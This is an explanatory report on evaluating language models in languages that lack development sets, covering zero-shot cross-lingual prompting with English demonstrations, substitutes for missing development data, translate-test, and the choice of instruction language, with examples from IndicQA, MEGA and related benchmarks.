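# Zero-shot cross-lingual prompting: evaluating language models in languages that have no development set

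## What zero-shot cross-lingual prompting is

Zero-shot cross-lingual prompting is a method for testing a language model in a language (the target language) that has test questions but no separate solved examples. The evaluator starts the prompt with solved examples in another language (the pivot language), almost always English, and then asks the test question in the target language.

IndicQA shows how the need for zero-shot cross-lingual prompting arises. *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a reading test for eleven languages of the Indian subcontinent. Each item pairs a question with a Wikipedia passage on a topic close to Indian history or culture. For 13,283 of the 18,579 questions, the answer is at most five words copied from the passage. The others ask about text that the annotators held back, so the correct response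 is that the passage does not contain the answer. All the questions belong to the test set, and the script that loads IndicQA from Hugging Face lists no other portion. *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) compared models on 22 datasets covering 83 languages. For IndicQA, it gave the models English examples because the dataset had no development set.

A prompt of this kind, with only two examples and much shorter passages than the real ones, could look like this:

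```
Read the passage and answer the question. Copy the answer from the
passage, in the passage's own language. If the answer is not there,
write "unanswerable".
```

Passage: The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932. It carries
trains, cars and pedestrians.
Question: When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?
Answer: March 1932

Passage: The Danube rises in Germany and flows into the Black Sea.
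Question: How long is the Danube?
Answer: unanswerable

Passage: कोणार्क का सूर्य मंदिर ओडिशा में है। इसे तेरहवीं शताब्दी में राजा
नरसिंहदेव प्रथम ने बनवाया था।
Question: कोणार्क का सूर्य मंदिर किस राजा ने बनवाया था?
Answer:
```

The Hindi passage translates as "The Sun Temple at Konark is in Odisha. King Narasimhadeva I had it built in the thirteenth century", and the question as "Which king had the Sun Temple at Konark built?" The correct answer is नरसिंहदेव प्रथम, "Narasimhadeva I".

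The opening lines are the instruction, which describes the task in ordinary words. The two solved items in English are the demonstrations. The Hindi passage and question form the test item, and the model continues the text after the last "Answer:". The instruction, the set response "unanswerable", and the labels "Passage", "Question" and "Answer" on each item make up the prompt template, the wording that stays fixed while the content changes.

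The two demonstrations don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The model picks up the task from the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In the Konark prompt, both demonstrations have English answers, so only the instruction indicates that a Hindi question needs a Hindi answer. A model that responds "Narasimhadeva I" in Latin letters has understood the question but gets no credit from a scoring program that compares words.

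### What a development set does

Machine learning datasets usually come in three parts, all with known answers. Developers fit a model to the training set, compare versions of it on the development set (also called the validation set), and measure the chosen version on the test set. XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, has all three. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for multilingual models, lists 392,702 XNLI training items in English, 2,490 development items, and 5,010 test items in each language. IndicQA has between 1,517 and 2,017 test questions per language but no training or development set.

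Prompting needs no training set, but it needs a development set for three purposes. The most visible is to supply demonstrations. A handful is enough, but an evaluator who takes them from the test set has to remove those items from it, and the score then no longer covers the same questions as everyone else's.

A development set also lets the evaluator try several templates and keep the best. *MEGA* (Kabir Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) points out that model scores shift with the wording of the template and with the choice and order of examples. (MEGAVERSE, whose first author is Sanchit Ahuja, extends this benchmark.) Choosing a template on the test set would favour whichever one happened to suit those questions, and the score would overstate what the model can do on new ones.

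The least noticed use of a development set is checking that the scoring program reads answers correctly. MEGAVERSE reports that the Llama models scored 0 on IndicQA in every language, and leaves them out of its analysis. Such a result can mean that a model cannot do the task, or that it answered in English or wrapped its answer in a sentence the program could not parse. Evaluators can usually tell which by reading a few dozen outputs on development items. Having a development set is not enough by itself, though. The same models also scored 0 throughout on IndicXNLI, a version of XNLI in Indian languages that has development items.

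Low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few labelled datasets, often lack development sets, but a language with far more text can lack one for a particular dataset too. In the text collection that Doddapaneni and colleagues gathered for training, Hindi has about 6.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 2.5 million for Bodo and about 60,000 for Kashmiri. Hindi also has hundreds of millions of speakers, yet it has a development set in XNLI and none in IndicQA. Later work can supply missing development data. Endait, Ghatage and colleagues (2025), in *IndicSQuAD*, have since released translated question-answering data in nine Indic languages, with training, validation and test sets for each.

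### Assembling the prompt

MEGA gives the recipe for the prompt as a formula. Write $x_{\text{test}}$ for the test item, $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k)$ for the $k$ demonstrations, each an input with its correct answer, and $\mathcal{I}$ for the instruction. Two functions turn data into text. The template function $f_{\text{temp}}$ sets an input into its fixed wording. The verbalizer $f_{\text{verb}}$ turns a label into the word that stands for it in the prompt. With $\Vert$ for joining pieces of text end to end, the prompt is

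$$f_{\text{prompt}}(x_{\text{test}}) = \mathcal{I} \,\Vert\, f_{\text{temp}}(x_1) \,\Vert\, f_{\text{verb}}(y_1) \,\Vert \cdots \Vert\, f_{\text{temp}}(x_k) \,\Vert\, f_{\text{verb}}(y_k) \,\Vert\, f_{\text{temp}}(x_{\text{test}})$$

In the Konark prompt, $k$ is 2. The Danube item contributes $f_{\text{temp}}(x_2)$, its passage and question with their English headings, followed by $f_{\text{verb}}(y_2)$, the word "unanswerable". The test item has a template but no verbalized answer, which the model has to supply. MEGA used eight demonstrations for most datasets and four for question answering and summarization, where the texts are long.

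The verbalizer matters more in classification, where the dataset's labels may be awkward to generate. XNLI labels its pairs "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". MEGA's prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 replaces these with True, False and Neither, while its prompt for an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, uses Yes, No and Maybe. MEGA usually calls the instruction, template and verbalizer together the "template", and this report uses "prompt template" in the same way.

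MEGA then defines three prompting strategies. They differ only in the languages of the demonstrations and of the test item:

- In monolingual prompting, the $k$ demonstrations are in the same language as the test item. A Hindi question follows Hindi examples.
- In zero-shot cross-lingual prompting, the demonstrations come from a pivot language, which in MEGA is always English, and the test item stays in the target language.
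- In translate-test, the demonstrations are again in English, but the evaluator first runs the test item through a machine translator (Bing Translator in MEGA), so that the model sees nothing but English.

The instruction and template are in English in all three setups, so "cross-lingual" refers to the change of language between the demonstrations and the test item. For example, a monolingual Hindi prompt in MEGA has English wording around its Hindi examples.

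Translate-test avoids the need for Hindi data and often does well on classification tasks. It is harder to use on a dataset like IndicQA, where the correct answer is a span of words in the Hindi passage. Once the passage is translated into English, there is no simple way to match the model's English answer to that span. Ahuja and colleagues did not run translate-test on IndicQA in MEGA for this reason. They also had no Hindi examples to spare for monolingual prompting, so the remaining option was English demonstrations.

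### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

The Konark prompt is called "zero-shot" even though it contains two solved examples. A "shot" is a demonstration, and in most writing on language models, a "zero-shot" prompt has no demonstrations, only an instruction and the question. In "zero-shot cross-lingual prompting", "zero" refers only to demonstrations in the target language, and the prompt may include any number in the pivot language. This report uses "zero-demonstration prompting" for a prompt with no demonstrations in any language, and "monolingual few-shot prompting" for MEGA's monolingual strategy.

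| Procedure | Demonstrations in the pivot language | Demonstrations in the target language | Language of the test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-demonstration prompting | 0 | 0 | target |
| Zero-shot cross-lingual prompting | *k* | 0 | target |
| Translate-test | *k* | 0 | pivot, after translation |
| Monolingual few-shot prompting | 0 | *k* | target |

Both usages can appear in a single paper. MEGAVERSE uses "zero-shot cross-lingual" for IndicQA, where the prompt contains English demonstrations, and "zero-shot monolingual" for the Belebele reading test, where it contains none. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021), which evaluated the multilingual model XGLM, counts demonstrations in any language, so its "0-shot" rows are for prompts with no demonstrations. When it places English demonstrations before a Vietnamese test item, it reports results by the number of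 English examples. Readers therefore have to check the prompt to know whether a "zero-shot" score in a multilingual table was obtained with demonstrations.

*Cross-lingual Prompting* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds to the confusion by using nearly the same name for a different technique. That technique makes a model reason through questions in other languages, using one prompt to align the languages and another to solve the problem. It does not involve borrowed demonstrations.

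### Where the name comes from

The term "zero-shot" made more sense in its original cross-lingual setting. Around 2020, researchers tested multilingual models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on labelled examples of one task. Labelled examples were plentiful in English and scarce in other languages, so Hu and colleagues built XTREME, a benchmark covering 40 languages and nine tasks, around "zero-shot cross-lingual transfer", in which models get annotated training data in English but none in the target language. A model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of English examples and none in Swahili was "zero-shot" in Swahili. Developers could train each model once per task and then test it in every language. They also adjusted their training settings on English validation data, so they didn't need a Swahili development set. *XTREME-R* (2021), the successor benchmark, kept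 the English-only training.

IndicQA comes from this tradition, which is why it has no development set. Doddapaneni and colleagues designed it for zero-shot evaluation in the fine-tuning sense. They trained models on SQuAD, a large English question-answering dataset, chose the best configuration on English development data, and tested on the Indic questions, so only the test sets had to be in Indic languages. The missing development set became a problem when evaluators stopped fine-tuning and wanted a few Hindi examples to put in a prompt.

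Researchers soon began using English examples in prompts as well. In *Language Models are Few-shot Multilingual Learners*, Winata, Madotto and colleagues (2021) took models trained mainly on English and asked them to sort requests to a voice assistant by intent, such as wanting to see one's alarms. For each possible intent, they built a separate prompt of English requests marked true or false, added a request in German, French or Spanish, and measured how probable the model made the word "true". They then chose the intent with the highest confidence. On one dataset, where guessing would score about 15%, the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, was right on about 79% of German requests, 82% of Spanish and 78% of French. This shows that a model can perform a task in another language from English demonstrations alone, without any change to its weights. It is weak evidence about Hindi or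 Tamil, however, because the languages tested are close relatives of English, as Winata and colleagues acknowledge.

Winata and colleagues still reserved "zero-shot" for other settings. They labeled the results of older, fine-tuned systems "all-shot on source language, zero-shot on target language", which includes the source-language count that the shorter name omits, and they used "zero-shot in-context learning" for a prompt with only an instruction. *Multilingual Relation Classification via Efficient and Effective Prompting* (2022) likewise separates zero-shot in-context learning, with no examples, from zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, where the model first trains on English. In MEGA, Ahuja and colleagues applied the older label to prompting, describing their English-demonstration strategy as a test of zero-shot cross-lingual transfer during in-context learning. The demonstrations replaced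 the English training set.

The term has since spread beyond evaluation. Jiang, Drummond and Cohn (2025), in *Few-Shot Multilingual Open-Domain QA from 5 Examples*, use "zero-shot cross-lingual prompting" for a way of producing training data. For languages where even five annotated examples can't be obtained, they show a model question-and-answer pairs in English and have it write new pairs from passages in the target language.

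### When evaluators use it

MEGAVERSE uses monolingual prompting by default, and zero-shot cross-lingual prompting with English demonstrations when the target language has no development data. It prefers monolingual prompting because MEGA found that target-language demonstrations beat English ones on most datasets. For IndicQA, MEGAVERSE has no monolingual score to compare with its zero-shot cross-lingual score.

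Ahuja and colleagues did not apply the rule everywhere. They ran Belebele, a parallel reading test with the same questions translated into 122 languages, without demonstrations because it has no development set. They give the same reason for borrowing English demonstrations for IndicQA, which is not parallel because annotators wrote separate questions in each language. They do not explain why they treated the two tests differently. Belebele is multiple-choice, so a model needs only to return a letter, and an instruction may be enough to convey that. IndicQA requires an exact span of text, which is harder to convey without an example.

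## Choosing a substitute for the missing development set

An evaluator who has Hindi test questions but no other Hindi data can choose from at least seven substitutes for a development set. Each serves some of the same purposes and has its own drawback.

| Substitute | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| English demonstrations | Labelled English items for the same task | The examples don't show how to answer in the target language |
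| No demonstrations | A model that follows instructions well | The instruction alone has to convey the answer format |
| Demonstrations from another dataset in the target language | A dataset for the same task | Its subject matter and labelling rules may differ |
| A few items from the test set | Nothing new | The score covers fewer questions than other people's scores |
| Machine-translated English items | A translation system for the target language | Translation errors, which are most common in low-resource languages |
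| New items from a speaker | A writer and a checker for each language | Time and money, multiplied by the number of languages |
| Translate-test | A translation system, and answers that survive translation | The score measures the translator as well as the model |

### Different choices within one benchmark

In MEGAVERSE, Ahuja and colleagues used three of these substitutes. They put English demonstrations before IndicQA questions and none before Belebele questions. For IN22, a translation test for the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, their demonstrations were eight random sentence pairs from the development set of FLORES-200, a separate dataset with human translations in about 200 languages. Tamil prompts for IN22 therefore contained Tamil examples, unlike those for IndicQA. Few tasks other than translation have a development set in so many languages.

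MEGA also mixes strategies. The scores in its main results table come from monolingual prompting, except those for the reading tests IndicQA and XQuAD, which come from English demonstrations. Ahuja and colleagues picked demonstrations from whatever training or validation data each dataset had. For XQuAD, IndicQA and a third reading test, TyDiQA-GoldP, they ran the models on the validation data because they had no public test set. TyDiQA-GoldP still had training questions to use as demonstrations, but XQuAD and IndicQA had none. (MEGA counts IndicQA's single portion as validation data, while the loading script on Hugging Face calls it a test set.) Comparing the IndicQA or XQuAD column with the others therefore means comparing prompting methods as well as tasks.

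### English demonstrations or none

English demonstrations are not always available either. Belebele has only test questions in every language, including English, so Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (*The BELEBELE Benchmark*, 2024) built a pool of examples from other English multiple-choice datasets.

They fine-tuned some smaller multilingual models on this pool. For prompting, they took demonstrations from it only for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. Each prompt for a base model contained five English examples, and the score was the average of three runs. GPT-3.5-Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2, which have had that training, got an English instruction and no examples. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 averaged 48.0% over the 122 languages, and the chat version 41.5%. That difference does not measure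 the value of English demonstrations, because chat training had changed the model as well. The base version also scored higher in English, 90.9% to 78.8%.

English demonstrations can also lead a model to reject questions in other languages. When Ahuja and colleagues put them before Quechua and Haitian Creole questions in MEGA, GPT-3.5-Turbo often output, "I'm sorry, but the premise is not in a language that I understand." It almost never did this with demonstrations in the target language. The older text-davinci-003 often scored about as well with English demonstrations as with target-language ones, so the problem depends on the model.

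Some recent benchmarks use no demonstrations. *Global PIQA* (2025) is a test of everyday knowledge that more than 350 researchers built by hand. One part has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, written by native speakers for their own language. The other covers 131 varieties with translations of 103 English questions. For models that follow instructions, the organisers list the options in an English template and tell the model to end with "The best answer is" and a letter. A program then searches the response for that phrase. For base models, they compare the probability of each option, and they warn that this can be difficult without demonstrations. The strongest commercial systems averaged over 90% on both parts without any examples.

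Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also gave no demonstrations in *CulturALL*. Their 2,610 questions in 14 languages mostly call for short free-form answers, so they asked models to answer in as few words as possible and had GPT-4o judge whether each response matched the reference answer. Such a judge accepts wording that would fail an exact match, which removes one reason for showing examples.

Good demonstrations can lower a score. *Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation* (2025) reports a case in which a fixed set of high-quality translation pairs did much worse than no examples. A run without demonstrations takes little compute, and comparing scores with and without the borrowed examples shows whether they help.

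### Demonstrations in the target language

Another dataset for the same task may supply examples in the target language, as FLORES-200 did for IN22. For Hindi question answering, Endait and colleagues have released translated training and validation sets that can serve this purpose. These sets do not match IndicQA perfectly, because its annotators wrote their own questions on Indian subjects.

Choosing examples similar to the test item gets better results from a borrowed pool. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) translated from English into ten low-resource languages and picked the examples for each prompt with BM25, which ranks texts by shared words. Fifty examples chosen with BM25 worked about as well as 250 chosen without it, and 250 chosen with it worked about as well as 1,000 chosen without it.

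The test set itself is the other readily available source of examples. *Kakugo* (2026), a project that trains small models for 14 low-resource languages, removed the first three items from each of its test sets, including Belebele, and used these items as demonstrations.

Taking a few prompt examples from a large test set barely affects scores. IndicQA has at least 1,517 questions in every language, so removing four cannot move a score by more than about 0.3 points. Monolingual prompting on IndicQA was therefore possible.

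Removing questions can change the score more when the test set is small. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and three questions are then removed. If the model got all three right, its score falls to 87 out of 97, or 89.7%. If it got all three wrong, its score rises to 90 out of 97, or 92.8%.

Scores on such small sets are noisy. In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026), the Global PIQA score in Igbo moved by up to 16 points between consecutive training checkpoints, while German benchmarks moved by about one point. Some of that movement may reflect real changes in the model, but a 100-question test cannot separate them from noise. The test is also too small to split off a useful development set. At 90% accuracy, a score on 20 questions has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so it could only distinguish templates that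 differ greatly in accuracy.

In a parallel benchmark, the evaluator should remove the same items in every language so that all the languages share one set of questions. Belebele has 900 questions on 488 passages, so 412 passages have two questions each. An evaluator who uses one of a pair as a demonstration should also drop the other. Otherwise, the model will be tested on a passage that already appears in its prompt with a solved question.

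Evaluation software sometimes takes demonstrations from the test set by default. The LM Evaluation Harness, which Global PIQA's organisers used for their test, looks for them in the training set, then the validation set, then the test set. The code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Class* logs a warning that using the test set is "not recommended". Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation library, also falls back on the evaluation questions, according to Hugging Face's *Tasks*.

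If the task's settings don't name a source of demonstrations, the harness's fallback may show the model a question with its answer and then ask the same question. The harness passes the current question to the sampler, so that the sampler can skip it, only if the settings name the test set as the source. Naming the test set explicitly avoids the problem and keeps every question in the score, since each one gets demonstrations from among the others. lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task* also describes settings for writing fixed examples into the task file, which is a convenient way to add English demonstrations or a speaker's own items.

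### Machine-translated demonstrations

Machine translation can turn English development items into target-language demonstrations. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) compared demonstrations translated by Google's translation service with examples originally in the language of the question.

The most extensive evidence on machine-translated material concerns test sets, not demonstrations. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) used NLLB, an open translation model, to translate the test questions of four English datasets into 198 languages. For languages that already had human translations, they compared several multilingual models' scores on the human and machine versions.

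The average difference was small, below 1.5 points according to the paper's introduction and about 2.6 according to its results section. The ranking of languages from easiest to hardest also stayed similar, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 depending on the model and task.

Individual languages differed by much more. On XStoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a short story, Aya-101 scored eight points lower on the machine translations in Basque, Burmese and Russian. On XCOPA, a two-option test of cause and effect, XLM-R scored 59% on the machine translation into Quechua and 49% on the human one. Guessing gives 50%, so at least one of the Quechua scores is weak evidence about the model.

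Rajaee and colleagues also tried to filter out bad translations. They had another language model, Gemma 3, mark the serious errors in each item, and removed items with more than two. After filtering, the gap between human and machine translation narrowed in 12 of 35 combinations of language and task, stayed the same in 19 and widened in 4. They nevertheless conclude that filtering usually reduces the gap.

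The comparison also covers at most 25 languages, because the others had no human translation. Evaluators are most likely to need machine translation for those other languages, and *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) points out that errors are more likely in languages with fewer resources.

*Global PIQA* gives more direct evidence about such languages because native speakers corrected the machine translations of its 103 English questions. They changed about 25 characters per question on average, but 274 in Ekpeye and 209 in Idoma, two languages of Nigeria. Some problems had no good fix, and the organisers dropped one question about sugar because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve".

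How an evaluator splits an item for translation also matters. When Global PIQA's organisers translated a question and its options together, the model sometimes corrected the wrong options, which makes a multiple-choice item unusable. When they translated the pieces separately, details such as grammatical gender and number format no longer matched. IndicQA would have a similar problem, since a separately translated answer may not appear word for word in the translated passage.

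A small mistake in a demonstration probably does less harm than one in a test item, because a demonstration mainly conveys the task and the format, while a faulty test item can directly lower a model's score. But a fixed demonstration appears in every prompt, so it is worth asking a speaker of the language to read the four or eight translated items before using them.

### New items from a speaker

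If a speaker is available, that person could also write the demonstrations from scratch. This avoids translation errors and leaves the test set whole.

*Global PIQA* illustrates the work involved in writing new items. Its contributors had almost three months to write at least 100 items per language, in return for co-authorship. One group spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends. On a second reading, native speakers still changed 7.3% of the items and replaced 22 Malayalam items that made no sense. The organisers also found two datasets in which many of the correct answers were mislabelled.

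Language models did not save much of this work. One group that drafted items with a model kept 14.6% of them, and another kept 22.0%.

Eight items take far less work than 100 but need the same second check. They are enough for demonstrations but too few for comparing templates. The organisers of a new benchmark can more easily supply a proper development set. Global PIQA's contributors produced about 29,100 usable items, of which the official set uses 13,600. Some of the surplus could be used for development, although it is spread very unevenly across languages.

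### Translating the test question

Translate-test, the main alternative to English demonstrations, did well in 2023. In MEGA, Ahuja and colleagues found that, compared with monolingual prompting, translation raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average from 62.1% to 64.3% on XNLI and from 87.7% to 93.8% on XStoryCloze. But it lowered the average from 70.0% to 67.2% on PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

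Translation into English helped most in low-resource languages. GPT-4 answered 77.6% of Burmese XStoryCloze questions correctly in Burmese and 93.2% in English translation. In many better-resourced languages, GPT-4 did as well or better without translation. Translation did not close the gap with English. It raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on Urdu XNLI from 49.1% to 54%, but the model scored 76.2% on the English version.

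Bandarkar and colleagues found a larger effect from translating Belebele questions into English, with no demonstrations in either condition. Across 91 languages, the chat version of Llama 2 averaged 44.1% on the original questions and 57.1% on the English translations. Translation helped in 68 languages, and the model did clearly better without it only in German and Italian.

All of these datasets favour translation because their questions were first written in English and human translators produced the other versions. Translating them back into English recovers something close to the original wording. IndicQA has no English original, so translation doesn't have this advantage there.

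CulturALL is a better guide to such tests because its questions concern local customs and rules, and annotators wrote them in their own languages, with some drafts from GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, again without demonstrations, scored 44.48% on the original questions and 36.40% on their English translations. Lin and colleagues suggest that translation loses cultural cues in the original wording.

The result comes from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, so the English questions may also have led it to less useful pages. Because the model is also much newer than those in the 2023 comparisons, it is hard to tell how much of the reversal comes from better multilingual models and how much from the kind of question.

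Other work suggests that both the model and the method of translation matter. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tested whether models could match a claim to an existing fact-check. Translation into English helped in most settings. When the prompt included examples, it improved one score for Llama 3.1 by 16% but made Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 7B worse.

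*Beyond English* (2025) compared translating all of the prompt, none of it, or only selected parts, and found that selective translation consistently did best. This approach might even suit IndicQA. An evaluator could translate the question and leave the passage in Hindi, so that the model can still copy its answer from the passage.

### A short decision list

1. If another dataset in the target language covers the same task, take the demonstrations from it.
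2. If no such dataset exists but speakers are available, have one write four to eight items and another check them.
3. If the test set has a thousand or more questions per language, take a few out as demonstrations. Remove the same ones in every language of a parallel benchmark, and state how many questions remain.
4. If the test set is small, the model follows instructions well and the answer is a letter or a label, use no demonstrations.
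5. If the model is a base model, or the answer has to take an exact form, use English demonstrations and state the answer language in the instruction.
6. Use machine-translated demonstrations only if someone who reads the language can check them.
7. Run translate-test as a second score if the answers survive translation. Expect it to look best on questions that began in English.
8. Compare any set of demonstrations with a run that has none, and report the choice separately for each dataset.

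## Choosing the language of the instructions

Whatever stands in for the missing development set, the prompt still needs an instruction and a template, and the evaluator has to choose a language for them. The Konark prompt puts an English instruction around a Hindi passage and question. A Hindi instruction for the same item could read:

```
गद्यांश पढ़कर प्रश्न का उत्तर दीजिए। उत्तर गद्यांश से ज्यों का त्यों लिखिए।
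यदि उत्तर गद्यांश में न हो, तो "उत्तर नहीं है" लिखिए।
```

In English, the Hindi instructions are "Read the passage and answer the question. Write the answer exactly as it appears in the passage. If the answer is not in the passage, write 'there is no answer'." The headings would become गद्यांश (passage), प्रश्न (question) and उत्तर (answer), and the scoring program would have to look for "उत्तर नहीं है" instead of "unanswerable". The passage and question would not change.

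### Why English became the default

Convenience explains much of the use of English instructions. Prompting in the target language on IndicQA would take eleven instructions, each with a writer and a checker, while one English instruction serves every language. An error in the Odia instruction would lower only the Odia score, and an evaluator with no Odia development data could easily mistake the drop for a weakness of the model. Most models have also been trained on far more instructions in English. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2024), who oppose prompting in English, note in *The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models* that data for training models to follow instructions is expensive to create and that most languages have little of it.

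A second reason to use English templates was that they scored higher in early experiments. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* tested the 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM model on 400 XNLI items in each of English, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi. Without demonstrations, the model averaged 45.2% across the four languages with an English template and 41.7% with templates that native speakers wrote for each language.

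The averages don't show the large differences in both directions. On Chinese items, the English template scored 48.5% and the Chinese one 33.5%, about chance for three labels. On Spanish items, the Spanish template scored 46.2% and the English one 37.5%. The Chinese template also scored 33.5% on English items, so it seems not to have worked for this model in any language. With four demonstrations in the prompt, the Spanish template scored 46.7% across all four languages, compared with 47.0% for the English one. One wording that works badly can therefore be mistaken for an effect of language.

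In MEGA, Ahuja and colleagues ran a similar check on text-davinci-003, with demonstrations in the target language, before choosing English templates for all their experiments. English templates scored higher than native-language ones on all four classification datasets they tried: 58.3% to 54.4% on XNLI, 67.1% to 64.2% on PAWS-X, 77.6% to 73.1% on XCOPA, and 49.6% to 38.7% on IndicXNLI.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both models are several generations old. The comparisons also favoured English, because MEGA's native-language templates came from Bing Translator and every test set in both studies was translated from English. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* warns that the English templates may owe part of their success to the translated test sets.

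### Translated instructions and independently written ones

Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both advantages in *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*. ("Translationese" is wording that marks a text as a translation.) They used only test sets that were not translations. They listed what each instruction had to convey, and GPT-4 wrote a version in each language directly from that list and checked that the versions matched. Native speakers improved the phrasing. For comparison, the researchers also translated the English instructions with Bing Translator.

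They tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, without demonstrations, in up to seven languages. The table gives the models' mean scores. These are percentages of correct answers, except for the reviews, which are scored by F1 because it also penalises a model for overusing one label.

| Task | English instruction | Independently written target-language instruction | Machine-translated instruction |
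|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a difficult word with a simpler one | 40.0 | 42.5 | 36.7 |
| Copy the answer out of a passage | 32.4 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| Sort reviews, with English label words | 89.1 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Sort reviews, with target-language label words | 72.9 | 75.0 | 70.7 |

The first row shows that a poor translation can reverse a conclusion. English instructions score about three points higher than machine-translated ones, but two and a half points lower than independently written ones. The Japanese translation had left out numerical information in the English instruction.

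On the passage task, which is the closest to IndicQA, English instructions still led by almost eight points, even against better-worded target-language instructions. Enomoto and colleagues traced part of the gap to how closely the models followed instructions. With target-language instructions, the model based on Llama 3 gave answers containing text that was not in the passage 61% of the time, compared with 46% with English instructions. On the Japanese questions, it also replied 28 times that the passage had no information on the question, compared with three times with English instructions.

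Every question in those test sets had an answer, so such replies always lost points. IndicQA, however, has over 5,000 questions that the passage does not answer. A Hindi instruction might therefore raise scores on those questions and lower them on the rest, so an evaluator who tries both instructions should look at the two groups separately.

On the passage task, English instructions raised the share of answers in the wrong language from 2.2% to 4.3% for the Llama-based model and from 1.5% to 4.4% for Qwen2. The Llama-based model's wrong-language answers tended to be in English and Qwen2's in Chinese. The shares are small, but each such answer scores zero under exact matching.

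The review task shows that the verbalizer should be chosen as carefully as the instruction. Models did better when the instruction and label words were in the same language, and English for both worked best overall. That advantage came almost entirely from two of the models. Qwen2 scored 90.6 with everything in English and 89.5 with everything in the target language.

All of this evidence concerns well-resourced languages, such as German, Japanese and Indonesian. Enomoto and colleagues could not extend the design to low-resource languages because untranslated datasets in those languages are scarce and native speakers are hard to recruit. Evaluators who lack development data often face the same shortages.

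### Reasoning in English or in the target language

For low-resource languages, some of the most recent evidence comes from Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSEA*, a benchmark of 12 Southeast Asian languages. They compared two prompts on school mathematics and science problems. The first was in English, with an instruction to reason step by step in English. The second was a full translation into the language of the problem, with an instruction to reason in that language.

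The English prompt did as well or better on both subjects. The gap was wider in science than in mathematics, and wider in the eight low-resource languages, which include Burmese, Khmer and Lao, than in the four high-resource ones. The science questions were originally Indonesian, so the result cannot come simply from translating English questions back towards English.

The comparison changes both the language of the instructions and the language of reasoning, though. A model that does badly with the Lao prompt may have trouble understanding Lao instructions or working through a problem in Lao, and the scores do not show which. An evaluator could also combine an English instruction with a request to reason in Lao, or the reverse. A model may also change its language of reasoning without being asked. In MEGA, Ahuja and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5-Turbo, when given English explanations in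 its demonstrations, often translated the problem into English before solving it.

Stronger models depend less on English. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same with both prompts in mathematics. In the main experiments, where Han and colleagues told every model to reason in the language of the problem, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 96.4% of the mathematics problems in the low-resource languages and 99.2% in English. Reasoning in English could add only a few points to that score. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters solved 93.2% in English but only 36.2% in the low-resource languages, so the choice of prompt could make a much larger difference for it.

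### Tasks, models and languages

English instructions can work better even when a task depends on local culture. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of 14 emotions a short scenario, sometimes with a picture, would produce. Native speakers set the correct answers separately for each of seven languages, because the same scene can evoke different emotions in different people. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many East Asian readers but may look peaceful or festive to others.

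Writing the instructions in the same language as the test scenarios can lower accuracy. On Japanese scenarios with pictures, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was right 30.5% of the time with Japanese instructions, 39.3% with Arabic ones and 44.1% with English ones. With about 400 scenarios, differences this large are unlikely to be noise. Dai and colleagues found that English instructions worked best across the languages, both for this model and for a smaller one, Qwen3-VL-8B.

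They suggest that English dominates the training data and that matching the language may bring out cultural stereotypes, but they tested neither explanation. The Arabic result is hard to reconcile with a simple lack of Japanese training data, so the Japanese wording may have been at fault, as the Chinese template seems to have been with XGLM.

English may also be the better choice when instructions are long and detailed. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) studied judges, models that grade other models' answers, in English, Spanish and Basque. Each item came with a scoring rubric. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judges, some on fully translated material and some on material that kept the rubric in English, then tested both kinds with translated and English rubrics.

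Judges trained with English rubrics and judges trained on fully translated material both did better when tested with English rubrics. In those tests, the first group reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores and the second reached 0.56. These figures do not isolate the effect of the rubric's language, because the second group switched rubric language between training and testing and had learned from uncorrected machine translations. The study also involves fine-tuning, so it is an indirect guide for someone who only writes prompts.

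Two other studies found a slight advantage for instructions in the target language. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, tested system prompts, which are general directions that come before the task. They built 1,000 of them from fragments describing a role, a tone or a way of reasoning, and compared the English versions with translations into the language of the question, using three models, three benchmarks and five languages.

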